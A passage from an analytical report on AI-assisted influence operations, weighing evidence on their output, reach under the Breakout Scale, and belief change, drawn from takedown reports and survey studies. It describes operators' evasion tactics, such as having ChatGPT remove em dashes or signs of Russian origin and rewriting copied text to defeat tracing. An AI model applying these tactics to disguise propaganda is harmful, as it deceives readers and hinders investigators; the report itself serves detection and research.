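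Wack and colleagues collected nearly everything the site published and compared articles from before and after that date, using the 22,889 published from April to November 2023. Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. The site had slowed down in the two months before the switch, so they used the busier period before the slowdown as the baseline to avoid counting a recovery as an effect of AI.

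The site's subjects changed too. A language model scored articles from June and October from 0 to 1 on how clearly they dealt with given topics. The average score rose from 0.29 to 0.69 for guns and from 0.61 to 0.83 for crime. Both increases remained after the researchers controlled for mentions of Israel and Ukraine, which mattered because Hamas attacked Israel less than three weeks after the switch.

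Wack and colleagues measured the range of topics using entropy, which is low when an article stays within one topic and high when it spreads across many. Average entropy rose from 0.29 to 0.45, which they interpret as greater diversity of topics on the site. But because they averaged the entropy of individual articles, a site with 28 articles, each on a different topic, would score close to zero. The increase therefore shows that individual articles mixed more topics. Better evidence of a wider range is that the site started drawing on mainstream outlets such as Fox News and on Russian-language state media, which it could now translate and slant.

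The researchers tested persuasion by showing 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from each period. Both sets raised agreement with the articles' main claims. The older articles, which professional writers had produced for other outlets, were slightly more persuasive than those produced with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. Readers found the site about equally credible whichever set they read.

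It is less clear why output rose. Before the switch, DCWeekly wasn't paying anyone to write, and copying an article takes almost no work, so AI can't have saved it much on drafting. AI did let the site draw on more source articles, because they no longer had to be in English with the right slant. Operators also used AI to choose stories. Some articles accidentally included the model's importance score and its explanation, such as a 75 for a report on alleged abuses at the US tax agency. Wack and colleagues say they can't rule out that the firm also hired more people or changed its plans at the same time. With only one site and no comparison group, the figure of 2.4 may overstate what AI contributed.

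Rewriting also makes an article's source harder to trace, a benefit that a cost model leaves out. The researchers could trace every older article to its source by searching for the text, but after the switch such searches found nothing. Copied posts are a standard clue to networks of fake accounts. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* discusses the equivalent change on social media, where campaigns that used to repeat one message across many accounts can have AI reword it for each.

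The study has no readership figures. In the uplift formula, its findings suggest that ē_model − ē_alt was about zero, so any uplift had to come from extra exposures, N_model − N_alt, which nobody measured. More articles may not have brought more readers, because most were there to make the site look like a real newspaper. The site's purpose was to launder more than a dozen invented stories, mainly about Ukrainian corruption. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of Congress, repeated one about President Zelenskyy buying yachts. The operators had crafted these stories carefully, and the study does not attribute them to AI.

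The saving may have mattered most when operators had to start again after being exposed. An operator who can fill a new site with plausible news in a few days loses less when someone exposes the old one. After the BBC exposed DCWeekly in December 2023, several near-identical sites posing as newspapers from other American cities appeared within months. CopyCop, a Russian-linked operation that also uses language models to rewrite news, set up more than 200 websites in 2025, according to Sadek and Fulde-Hardy.

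### The International Burke Institute

DCWeekly stopped copying when it got AI, but other operators still find copying good enough. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts, very likely Russian, that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community in Israel. The institute's website listed eminent scholars and ranked countries on a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* reports that at least three of the listed experts had worked for the same American think tank, and that none of them had heard of the institute.

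ChatGPT wrote social media posts linking to the website and replies to real users on the newsletter platform Substack. It also made logos for a dozen Telegram channels, summarized the channels' activity in Russian and wrote German posts for one of them. The operators told it to remove any signs that they were Russian.

It did not write the website's articles. OpenAI checked a sample of 36 and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet, some published under the wrong author's name. One study of migration appeared under the name of an Australian professor of food science. OpenAI can't rule out that other companies' models helped with the rest of the site, but copying articles doesn't require a model.

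This case is a problem for tests of propaganda writing. The operation's most substantial text was genuine scholarship, which gave the institute authority that a generated article might not have given it. AI was used largely to write short notices promoting a think tank's publications, a task few models would refuse.

The operators also didn't use AI everywhere it would have helped. An article on German politics mentioned "the Svetofor coalition", apparently a machine translator's rendering of the Slavic word for "traffic light", the nickname of Germany's former government. ChatGPT would probably not have made that mistake. Musser raises the possibility that propagandists settle for whatever is good enough instead of looking for the cheapest or best method. If so, a model's abilities set only an upper limit on what it adds to an operation, and the operators' habits determine how far below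 that limit they stay.

### Low-quality content by choice

All nine operations Graphika examined used AI. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy judged that it let operators produce more content faster, but that quality remained low. They found poor grammar, profile pictures with the AI tool's watermark still on them, and AI-generated presenters whose lips didn't match their words. Falsos Amigos published images with the logo of the Chinese state broadcaster whose articles it was disguising. The pro-China network Shadow Play had made more than 4,500 video essays with AI voiceovers by 2023.

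These cases can't show that AI makes propaganda worse, because Sadek and Fulde-Hardy had no matching sample from before AI. Careless operations are also easier to find, so any polished ones are probably missing from their sample. The report came out in November 2025, but several of its examples date from 2023 and 2024, when video tools were much weaker, so stiff presenters may be a temporary problem.

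Careless text is harder to blame on the technology. Even GPT-3's text could pass for human, so an operator who publishes a headline with the prompt still in it has chosen not to pay a reviewer. In Musser's model, skipping review is sometimes rational. Review accounts for most of the cost of an AI-assisted comment, and an operator paid by the post has little reason to pay for it. Sneer Review looks like the work of such an operator, since its accounts argued both for and against China, which suggests a contractor serving several clients.

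Better text quality scores don't help predict what such operators will publish, because these operators aren't using the quality that models already offer. It seems safer to predict more output of the same quality. *Pundit by Prompt* (Sadek and Turner, July 2026) reported more than 300 accounts and other outlets posting video or audio with recurring AI personas or deepfakes of public figures.

Low-quality content can still attract an audience. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes more than two dozen channels that mixed AI-made war news with invented events and gained close to two million subscribers. The channels appear to have sought views rather than political influence. Their synthetic hosts and duplicated footage would score poorly on most credibility ratings, but the videos were cheap enough to make that the channels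 could keep posting until some became popular.

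## Reach: what takedown reports and monitoring groups find

Publishing more gives an operator more chances to be seen, but the operator also needs followers, a platform's recommendations, or an editor or politician who passes the story on. Outsiders can rarely count how many people saw the content, because platforms show view numbers for only some posts and news sites seldom reveal how many people read an article. Investigators therefore mostly grade how far an operation's content has spread instead of how many people saw it.

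### The Breakout Scale

Ben Nimmo devised the usual grading system before joining OpenAI as an investigator. In *The Breakout Scale* (2020), Nimmo sorts operations into six categories.

| Category | How far the content spreads |
|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
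| 4 | Mainstream media amplify it |
| 5 | High-profile people, such as celebrities or political candidates, amplify it |
| 6 | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence |

Nimmo wanted investigators to be able to rate an operation as soon as they found it, using evidence that others could check. They don't need to know the operators' goals, and Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* (2020) points out that they don't have to measure changes in the targets' behaviour either. This makes the scale practical, but it also means that a rating doesn't measure belief change. Ratings also leave out cost, so a campaign by 400 paid staff gets the same rating as one by a single person with a chatbot if their content travels equally far.

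The categories are only ranks, so an operation in a higher category may have reached fewer people. If a regional newspaper reprinted the *Coast Courier*'s story about dead fish and 200 people read it, the operation would rate Category 4. A video that two million people watched on several social networks would stay in Category 3 if no journalist or public figure mentioned it. A call for violence puts an operation in Category 6 whether or not anyone sees it.

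So a rating is better evidence of whether anyone outside the operation chose to share the content than of the number of exposures (N), and it can't replace N in the formula for an operation's effect.

### Seven tweets from one prompt

The clearest evidence on what determines exposure comes from an operation OpenAI named Fish Food. In February 2026, OpenAI reported banning ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. The users usually prompted ChatGPT in Russian and asked for posts in Russian, English or Spanish. Some of the posts appeared under Rybar's name, and others on X and Telegram accounts that declared no connection to it. Some of those accounts seemed to belong to people in other parts of the world.

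The main user once asked for seven tweets in a single prompt. OpenAI's investigators searched for the text and found six of the tweets on X, each posted by a different account. They gave view counts for the most-viewed and least-viewed tweets.

| | Most-viewed tweet | Least-viewed tweet | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views | more than 150,000 | 57 | about 2,600 |
| Followers of the account | more than 600,000 | 827 | about 725 |

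OpenAI concluded that the number of followers was a more likely explanation for the difference than the AI origin of the text.

The case resembles an experiment because the same model wrote all the tweets from the same prompt, for the same user. Differences in the model's ability therefore can't explain why one tweet got 2,600 times as many views as another. A test of text quality would probably have given the tweets similar scores. Forecasts of the two tweets' views based on those scores would have been about the same, so at least one would have been wrong by a factor of about 50 or more.

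This comparison is not an experiment because nobody assigned the tweets to accounts at random. The operators may have given the best tweet to the biggest account, or posted it at a better time. The seven texts came from one prompt but were not identical. OpenAI also picked out the two extremes, and two accounts are too few to establish how views depend on followers. If views rose in proportion to followers, the larger account's tweet would have had about 41,000 views, based on the smaller account's numbers. It had more than three times that. OpenAI took the follower counts in January 2026, so they may have been different when the tweets were posted.

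The more basic limitation is that every tweet was AI-written, so the comparison can't show whether AI text attracts more or fewer views than human-written text would on the same accounts. It shows only that AI-written tweets can get extremely many or extremely few views.

Other evidence suggests that followers are only part of the explanation. Stop News, the Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts for video generators, ran a TikTok channel with an AI newsreader and about 1,900 followers. According to OpenAI, the channel's most-viewed video had 63,300 views, more than 700 times as many as the least-viewed, which had 87. The subject, the platform's recommendations, paid promotion or luck could all have contributed. Some of the difference might also come from the quality of the videos.

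When views are this uneven, cheap production can matter in a way that average figures hide. Suppose each post has a probability q of finding a large audience, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n posts succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each post has a 0.1% chance of success (q = 0.1%), a firm that publishes 100 posts has a 10% chance of at least one success, and a firm that publishes 1,000 has a 63% chance. AI could therefore increase reach by helping firms publish more, even if the typical post still fails. But Fish Food suggests that q depends heavily on the account, so a thousand tweets from accounts that nobody follows are less likely to produce a success than a thousand from Rybar.

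Rybar had also built its audience around its brand, not through the AI text, and many of its followers presumably agreed with it already. A post to them may be seen many times but change few opinions. Some of the apparent spread on Telegram was internal, because two of the four posts that OpenAI matched to one batch were quoting the other two.

The same user asked ChatGPT to edit proposals for interference in African politics, including an election team with local agents and large public events. The most ambitious project had an annual budget of up to $600,000. OpenAI found no sign that these activities took place and did not see mainstream outlets amplifying Fish Food's posts. It rated the operation at the top end of Category 3.

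### OpenAI's ratings in 2026

OpenAI's 2026 reports describe several operations, including Fish Food. The June report covers the two Chinese groups of accounts, one of which, Data Center Bandwagon, posted about data centres and electricity prices. The ratings for Bogus Bylines and Dark Clark come from the October report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*.

| Operation | Likely origin | Main uses of ChatGPT | Observed spread | Category |
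|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Bandwagon | China | Comments and images | No meaningful spread beyond its own activity | No separate rating |
| Tech and Tariffs | China | Comments and cartoons | Little or no engagement, on one platform | 1 |
| Fish Food | Russia | Posts in several languages | From 57 to more than 150,000 views for tweets from one batch | Top end of 3 |
| Trolling Stone | Several countries | Articles, translations and comments | Articles on Argentinian news sites | Low end of 4 |
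| No Bell | Russia | Long articles and posts | Articles on African news sites | Low end of 4 |
| Bogus Bylines | Iran | Editing articles, pitching them to editors, writing comments | Almost 100 published articles | 4 for articles, 2 for comments |
| Dark Clark | Russia | Internal reports | Press coverage, fact-checks and official denials | 5 |

The International Burke Institute, with its copied scholarship, reached the lower end of Category 3.

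The table does not rank operations by audience size. Trolling Stone ranks above Fish Food, although its Facebook posts typically got single-digit engagement and its pages had a few hundred followers. One Fish Food tweet got 150,000 views, but the operation had no newspaper articles.

The ratings also don't rise with the amount of public text that ChatGPT wrote. It supplied the comments and cartoons for Tech and Tariffs, which hardly anyone saw, but mostly edited or drafted internal paperwork for Dark Clark, which had the highest rating. Seven operations are too few to establish that AI writing reduces reach. More likely, operators with staff, money and contacts can reach the public by other means and use AI for office work, while operators with little beyond fake accounts use it to write comments for those accounts. If so, the model's contribution and the operation's reach both depend on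 the kind of operator, and we can learn little about the model from a rating of the whole operation.

OpenAI's ratings of influence operations have risen since it began giving them. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* recounts that the company's first report on such operations, in May 2024, covered five, none of them above Category 2. The increase could mean that operators have learned to use AI better, that OpenAI has become better at tracing content off its own service, or that it chooses more striking cases to publish. Too few cases have been published to separate these explanations. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) presents October's two operations as the first high-impact ones OpenAI has reported, but the company had already put Trolling Stone and No Bell in Category 4 in February.

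### Getting past an editor

In 2024, Nimmo told reporters that AI gave operators more volume and better translations but didn't solve their main problem, distribution. KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel* quotes the argument that generated content is of little use without a credible way to put it in front of people. Articles in real news outlets are the strongest evidence that AI can sometimes help with distribution too, because editors base the decision to publish partly on the text.

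In February 2025, OpenAI reported the first case it had seen of a Chinese operator placing long articles in mainstream Latin American outlets. The operator used ChatGPT to write the articles, which were in Spanish and denigrated the United States, and to generate comments.

No Bell did something similar in Africa. After a tip from Meta, OpenAI found a ChatGPT user, probably in Russia, who was writing long articles about African politics and receiving detailed edits from a manager. News sites in several countries published them, many under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a scholar with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles with that byline but no trace of Godsin in the Norwegian research database or the university's library. The author photograph matched a profile of a law student in St Petersburg.

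The user asked ChatGPT to write like a human journalist and sometimes to leave out em dashes, which many readers associate with AI text. A Ghanaian site published one article in which someone had deleted the dashes afterwards and left the sentences garbled. The operation did poorly on social media, where one of its Facebook pages had about 3,000 followers and three new ones had almost none.

Trolling Stone defended Konstantin Rudnev, a Russian arrested in Argentina whom press reports described as a cult leader. People in several countries used ChatGPT to write articles, translate them into Argentinian Spanish and generate comments about them. Six Facebook pages, all registered over two days in October 2025, posed as Argentinian news outlets and carried some of the articles. A set of instructions required each fake account to post 20 times a day. Most of the comments replied to the operation's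 own articles, so they created the appearance of discussion but may not have added any real readers. The operation's Category 4 rating is based on a few articles that reached regional news sites, although OpenAI couldn't confirm how they got there.

In Bogus Bylines, the same operators tried two methods, which allows a closer comparison. They used ChatGPT to refine English articles about the conflict between the US and Iran and to write pitches to editors under seven invented names. They also used it to generate batches of social media comments. The articles appeared in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. One outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers, according to Antoniuk. The comments got few likes, views or replies.

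The articles reached a much larger audience than the comments, although the same operators, with access to the same AI service, were behind both. The obvious difference is that editors published the articles to an existing audience. *Truth, Lies, and Automation* and similar studies test whether readers find AI text credible. Their results could help predict reach in cases like this, because if editors reject clumsy English, a model that writes well gives an operator a better chance of publication.

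Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI helped the Iranian operators produce language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish (*OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, 2026). That is plausible, particularly for people writing in a second language. But one competent writer could produce about 100 articles in 15 months, fewer than seven a month, without AI, so AI probably improved fluency or lowered the wage bill rather than increasing volume.

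Some of the outlets were also easy to publish in. One of the invented journalists posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the section carries a disclaimer saying staff don't review posts before publication. Posting there requires an account but no editor's approval. No Bell's garbled sentences suggest that some editors at other outlets didn't read very closely either.

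The number of people who read any of these articles is unknown. An article from an outlet with two million followers may reach a few hundred of them. Johnson notes that the Iranian articles often drew few comments or reactions, so they may have had small audiences despite the Category 4 rating.

This uncertainty also affects OpenAI's broadest finding, that across 30 operations in two and a half years, those that placed content in real media tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. On the Breakout Scale this is partly true by definition, since any amplification by mainstream media puts an operation in Category 4. To test the claim properly, someone would need to compare the outlets' readership figures with views of the fake accounts' posts.

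### Dark Clark

Dark Clark was the first operation that OpenAI placed in Category 5. Its operators were in Russia and targeted Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there, but also to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia.

The name comes from Mia Clark, an invented person through whom the operators appear to have controlled the Social Research Center. The centre presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. It hired local people, who apparently did their research in good faith and didn't know that a Russian group employed them. Antoniuk reports that much of what it published was their original work rather than AI text. OpenAI inferred from internal reports that discussed wages, hiring and dismissals that the Russians ran the centre rather than merely watching it.

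The operators used ChatGPT mainly for those reports. According to Bot Mutiny, in most cases OpenAI did not see them using its models to create campaign content. They did use ChatGPT for some fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of these fakes circulated online.

In one recording, which came out during anti-government protests in Bolivia in May 2026, a supposed employee of the state water company claimed that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The government denied this. In Ecuador, false audio clips portrayed the Ukrainian consul as insulting Ecuadorians, and a TikTok video spread the claim that the government was using shell companies to recruit citizens to fight against Russia. Fact-checkers responded to the video.

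In Peru, the operators claimed to have emailed schools in Lima while posing as a regional education authority. The email told them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles regard as responsible for atrocities. OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press, some of which included a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament.

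Most literate people, and probably every language model now on sale, could write a short email or a rumour about the water supply. The rumour was presumably effective because it came during protests, when people might believe it. A propaganda benchmark in which a model writes one post about a given claim would not measure the choice of claim, moment and victim.

Official denials also make the rating hard to translate into influence. When a government denies a rumour, the publicity counts towards the rumour's spread, even though the denial tells people that the rumour is false. For some of those who heard about the Bolivian recording from the denial, ē, the average effect per exposure, may have been close to zero or negative. But an operator who wants confusion during a protest may be satisfied with making the government respond at all.

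OpenAI warned against relying on the operators' accounts of their success, because the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with. The rating doesn't rest on those accounts alone, since the press reports and denials are public. But linking a public event to the operation sometimes depends on trusting an internal report that mentions it, and the operators could have listed real headlines that resulted from someone else's work.

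### Operations that don't need a crowd

The *Coast Courier*'s owners might get better results without trying to reach many people. Suppose one of their fake accounts joins the fishing group, chats about tides for six months and becomes friendly with 40 members. If the conversations eventually move each member by 5 points against the pipeline, the total is

40 × 5 = 200 points

That equals 10,000 exposures to articles that move readers by 0.02 points each. If one of the 40 sits on the planning committee, the effect on the pipeline could be much larger than you would expect from the sum. But the effort stays within one community on one platform, so it would rate Category 1, the same as the unread comments in Tech and Tariffs.

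In April 2025, Anthropic reported that an "influence-as-a-service" business had used Claude to run fake personas that promoted political narratives for paying clients. Claude wrote for the personas and decided when each should comment on, like or share real users' posts. None of the content went viral, but apparently the operators didn't need it to, because they were trying to build lasting relationships with real accounts.

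Anthropic called for measures "centered around relationship building and community integration" to use alongside the Breakout Scale. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, takes up the suggestion and argues that the scale suits operations that seek virality but fails for those that don't need wide exposure. It proposes also measuring people's individual interactions with AI, a fake account's integration into a community, and the information contained in AI models themselves.

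The paper says that its framework can accurately measure cases where the Breakout Scale has trouble. Checking this would require knowing the true effect of those cases, which takedown reports don't supply. The number of friendships a fake account has formed is useful, but it measures only opportunities to influence people. Some of the fishing group's members might enjoy the chat and ignore the remarks about the pipeline.

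Similar difficulties arise when operators approach people privately. OpenAI rated the public part of the Vague Focus operation at the low end of Category 2. It did not rate the operation's attempts at social engineering (manipulating particular people through direct contact) because it had too little evidence of their results. Private messages leave few public traces, so outside investigators will tend to underrate operations that depend on them.

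Chatbots create another route to readers that the scale doesn't cover. The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels in many languages. The sites attract few human readers, but chatbots that search the web can find and cite them. An article that nobody visits could still reach people through a chatbot's answers.

How often this happens is in dispute. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. About 33% of the answers repeated the story. Later that year Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues published *LLMs grooming or data voids?* in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. In their tests of four chatbots, 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites. They argued that chatbots used those sites mostly when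 reliable outlets had written little on the subject, not because the network had manipulated the models.

The two results differ partly because the tests used different questions. Alongside neutral and leading questions, NewsGuard included prompts from the point of view of someone who wanted to produce disinformation, which makes chatbots more likely to repeat false claims. Its figure may be a fair estimate for someone trying to extract the false story, and the lower figure is probably closer to what an ordinary user would see. Neither figure measures reach, because a false claim that appears in 5% of test answers has almost no audience if almost nobody asks the question. Estimating reach would require the chatbot companies' records of how often people ask about such subjects and which sites appear in the answers. Both tests are also more than a year old, and chatbots have changed considerably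 since.

### Detection, bots and interested parties

Takedown reports describe only operations that someone has caught, so it is hard to know whether they overstate or understate the reach of influence operations in general. A large operation gives investigators more to find, but a well-run one may both reach more people and make fewer mistakes that expose it.

Suppose there are 100 operations, of which 10 reach a wide audience. If investigators catch 60% of those 10 and 30% of the other 90, they find 6 that reached a wide audience and 27 that didn't. Wide-reaching operations then make up 18% of the reports, nearly twice their true share. If they are better hidden and investigators catch only 10% of them, their share of the reports falls to 1 in 28, or less than 4%. Since nobody knows the detection rates, the published ratings can't show what proportion of AI-assisted operations fail.

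OpenAI's reports are also selective because they begin with people who used its service. Investigators then search the internet for text that matches ChatGPT's output. They will find fewer matches if an operator rewrites the output, posts it in a private group or uses an open-weight model for the final version. The reports may therefore underestimate how far an operation spread. Account removals before an investigation, as in the Takaichi case, also hide part of the spread.

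Operations are also hard to count, because one operator can appear in several companies' reports. OpenAI linked an operation that Anthropic exposed in 2025 to the people behind A2Z, which OpenAI had disrupted a year earlier. Adding up the two companies' reports would count that operator twice, and each company's reports show only part of what it did.

Other errors make an operation's audience look too big. A view is at most one exposure, and ten views may come from one person or ten automated accounts. Operators can also buy followers and engagement, as NATO StratCom COE did in its tests. Vague Focus had an X account with 17,000 followers, but someone had created it in 2014 under another name, posted for three days and then left it unused until mid-2024. OpenAI suspected the account was hijacked, in which case most of those followers had never chosen to follow the operation.

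Investigators can make similar mistakes about media coverage. OpenAI originally put Stop News in Category 3, largely because the operation appeared to have partnerships with other outlets. It later concluded that the partnerships were probably fictional. A false claim on an operator's website can therefore raise a published rating.

OpenAI also has an interest in the ratings it gives. Low ratings suggest that misuse of its products does little harm, and high ones make its investigators look effective. The June cases also concerned OpenAI directly. Data Center Bandwagon criticized the data centres it depends on, and a network connected to Tech and Tariffs falsely claimed that ChatGPT had leaked users' data. OpenAI still gave Tech and Tariffs the lowest rating, which is some evidence that it didn't exaggerate the threat. Outsiders can check public posts and newspaper articles, but they can't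 check what the banned users asked ChatGPT to do, which they would need to know to judge how much the model contributed.

AI-made content can reach a large audience. The AI-made war videos that DFRLab tracked on YouTube, which are not from these reports, collected nearly two billion views. But an operation that uses AI may owe most of its reach to other things. According to Antoniuk, OpenAI said the operations in its October report closely resembled complex operations from before AI, with some of the work made easier. If so, much of their reach belongs to N_alt, the exposures the operators would have obtained anyway, and the Breakout Scale can't subtract those exposures.

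## Belief change: estimating the effect of campaigns outside the laboratory

Even an exact count of an operation's exposures would not show how many people changed their minds, and laboratory effects may not carry over to someone scrolling past the *Coast Courier*. Researchers have tried two ways of estimating the effect outside the laboratory. Some follow social media users through a real campaign and look for changes in their opinions. Others measure persuasion in an experiment, count exposures on a platform, and multiply the two.

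The main direct studies examine Twitter accounts that Russia's Internet Research Agency ran years before operators had usable language models. These studies can't show what AI adds, but they supply part of the missing baseline, E_alt.

### The Internet Research Agency on Twitter

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, linked surveys to Twitter data for 1,496 Americans. The polling firm YouGov surveyed them three times before the November 2016 election, starting in April, and asked afterwards how they had voted. The researchers also collected 1.2 billion posts made over eight months by the accounts these people followed, and searched them for posts by accounts that Twitter had linked to foreign governments.

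The researchers roughly estimated that 32 million Americans had at least one Russian post in their timelines. But 1% of the respondents accounted for 70% of the exposures, and 10% accounted for 98%. In the last month of the campaign, respondents received an average of four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The median respondent received no Russian posts. Most exposures came through retweets by ordinary accounts.

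The Russian posts also reached an audience whose votes they were unlikely to change. People who called themselves strong Republicans received about nine times as many of the posts as Democrats or independents did, and most of these Republicans presumably already preferred Donald Trump.

Eady and colleagues then compared each person's answers before and after the campaign. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's positions on eight issues, their view of how far apart the candidates stood, or their votes. The estimated effect on votes was a shift of 0.18 points away from Trump, with a 90% interval from 1.15 points away from him to 0.78 points towards him.

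An earlier study, *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes* (Bail, Guay and colleagues, 2019), reached a similar result for late 2017. In October and November of that year, the researchers surveyed 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who used Twitter at least three times a week. Twitter gave them the identities of 4,256 agency accounts, so they could see which respondents had liked, retweeted or followed one, or had a friend who mentioned one.

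The study measured six outcomes. Two concerned feelings about the other party, including whether respondents would mind a relative marrying one of its members. Two measured political views, and two measured which political accounts people followed. Interacting with the Russian accounts was not significantly associated with any of the six. People who followed mostly political accounts on their own side were the most likely to interact with the Russian ones, and those interactions made up about 0.1% of their likes, mentions and retweets.

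### What the null results rule out

A null result rules out only effects large enough for the study to have detected. In the main analysis by Bail and colleagues, 44 people interacted with a Russian account for the first time between the two surveys, and the researchers compared them with 1,106 who never did. A simple comparison of two groups has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about

2.8 × √(1/44 + 1/1,106) = 0.43 standard deviations

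at the usual threshold for significance. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. If answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, the study would probably have noticed a shift of 11 points and could easily have missed one of 5. The researchers' statistical model also adjusts for age, party and other characteristics, so it may have done somewhat better than this rough calculation suggests.

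They also ran a longer analysis, from February 2016 to April 2018, which raised the number of people who had interacted to 213. It again found no effect, but it measured only one outcome, a five-point scale from liberal to conservative. Where people place themselves on such a scale probably changes more slowly than their opinion of a particular policy.

Eady and colleagues used equivalence tests to determine how large a relationship their data could rule out. The table compares their result with the rough calculations for Bail and colleagues and with a field experiment on targeted issue advertising that Eady and colleagues cite. The last column assumes the same standard deviation of 25 points.

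| Evidence | Standard deviations | Points on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Bail and colleagues, main analysis: detectable effect | 0.43 | 11 |
| Bail and colleagues, longer analysis: detectable effect | 0.21 | 5 |
| Eady and colleagues: effect rejected for 17 of 18 attitudes | 0.2 | 5 |
| Targeted issue advertising: effect found | about 0.01 | 0.25 |

The Twitter studies therefore give good reason to doubt that the campaign influenced heavily exposed users as much as a typical message influences people in a laboratory. But the studies would have found the same null results if the campaign's posts had worked as well as professional political adverts, because they could not have distinguished so small an effect from zero.

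The interval for votes is more informative, because there is a natural standard of comparison. Trump won Wisconsin, the closest state needed for the victory, by 0.77 points. Eady and colleagues report that the shift towards Trump was below 0.7 points in 95% of their simulations, although the interval they give extends to 0.78, slightly above the Wisconsin margin. But that figure applies to Twitter users, who were about 21% of American adults, and each person who switches from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two votes. If nobody else was affected and Twitter users voted at the same rate as others, the upper end would have changed the margin by

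0.78 × 2 × 0.21 = 0.33 points

That is less than half of what Trump's opponent, Hillary Clinton, needed in Wisconsin, and she had to win other states too. On this evidence, Russian posts on Twitter are unlikely to have decided the election by persuading the people who saw them. The calculation doesn't cover the hacking of political opponents' emails or Russian content on Facebook, which the company estimated 126 million people could have seen.

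Neither study assigned exposure at random, so the estimates may be too high or too low. Comparing people with their own earlier answers removes fixed differences between them, but some would have changed their minds during the campaign anyway. Eady and colleagues could see which posts appeared in a user's timeline but not which ones the user looked at. Counting unseen posts as exposures tends to make a real effect look smaller. Their estimates also depend mostly on a few heavily exposed partisans, and undecided voters might have reacted differently to the same posts.

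*Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds*, a study of days when the agency trolled less, makes a related objection to the null result from 2017, that the estimate is confounded because exposure to the content was not random. It also cites a working paper in which Twitter users changed the frequency and tone of their tweets after the agency's bots contacted them. These changes are weak evidence that the campaign changed beliefs, because the working paper describes them as correlational and people can change how they tweet without changing their views.

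### Campaigns since generative AI

Comparable evidence on AI-assisted operations is scarce. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that AI has changed people's beliefs in a range of laboratory studies, but that evidence of its effectiveness in real-world settings remains limited. Wack and colleagues studied a real AI-assisted operation, DCWeekly, but tested its articles on survey participants rather than the site's own readers.

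*Disinformation* (2025), from the British security research centre CREST, summarizes a talk by Jacob Shapiro, a professor who studies influence operations, on the lessons of 2024's many elections. Shapiro found little direct evidence that operations have effects, and little sign that language models were amplifying propaganda. Direct exposure to operations in the US is tiny, so if they work there, it must be by some other route. Shapiro also said that Russian operatives' own performance measures overstate their impact.

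Two of Shapiro's points leave room for larger effects. First, research on political persuasion suggests that small, short-term effects are possible on less prominent issues, and a local gas pipeline is much less prominent than a presidential election. Second, almost no one has studied operations in conflict zones, where people may have few other sources of news and a rumour about an attack can affect what they do that day.

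The summary is brief and gives no figures, so it is best read as one specialist's judgement of the field. At least one of its claims, that only China and Russia still launch new operations, looks too strong. Bogus Bylines, which OpenAI traced to Iran, was placing articles from July 2025.

Some recent experiments come closer to ordinary media use, though they do not follow a covert campaign. In *Foreign influencer operations*, Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly (2026) built a working copy of TikTok and recruited about 8,600 Americans to use it for four minutes. Some saw real videos by influencers who praise China, others saw real videos from Chinese state media, and a comparison group saw non-political videos. Four fifths of the participants could skip any video, as on the real app.

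The influencers' videos made people more favourable to China, even when participants were free to skip them. Each extra minute of these videos raised favourability by about 0.1 on a four-point scale. Each extra minute of state media lowered it by 0.05, and people assigned to state media reported more anger. Participants who could skip watched both kinds of video for about equally long, so counting exposures or viewing time would have produced similar scores for the two despite their opposite effects.

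Incerti and colleagues can't say how much of the difference came from the messenger, because the influencers mostly showed modern cities and electric cars, while some state videos criticized the United States or displayed Chinese military power. Neither kind of video changed how many people clicked to sign a petition condemning the Tiananmen massacre. The researchers measured opinions immediately after viewing. They had also warned participants that they might see content from the Chinese government, which covert operators don't do.

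On the real TikTok, about 10% of the influencers' videos had reached 2.5 million views, compared with 5% of the state media videos, but pro-China influencers appeared fairly rarely in users' feeds. Many of them may also be independent people who earn money from the videos, in which case they aren't running an influence operation.

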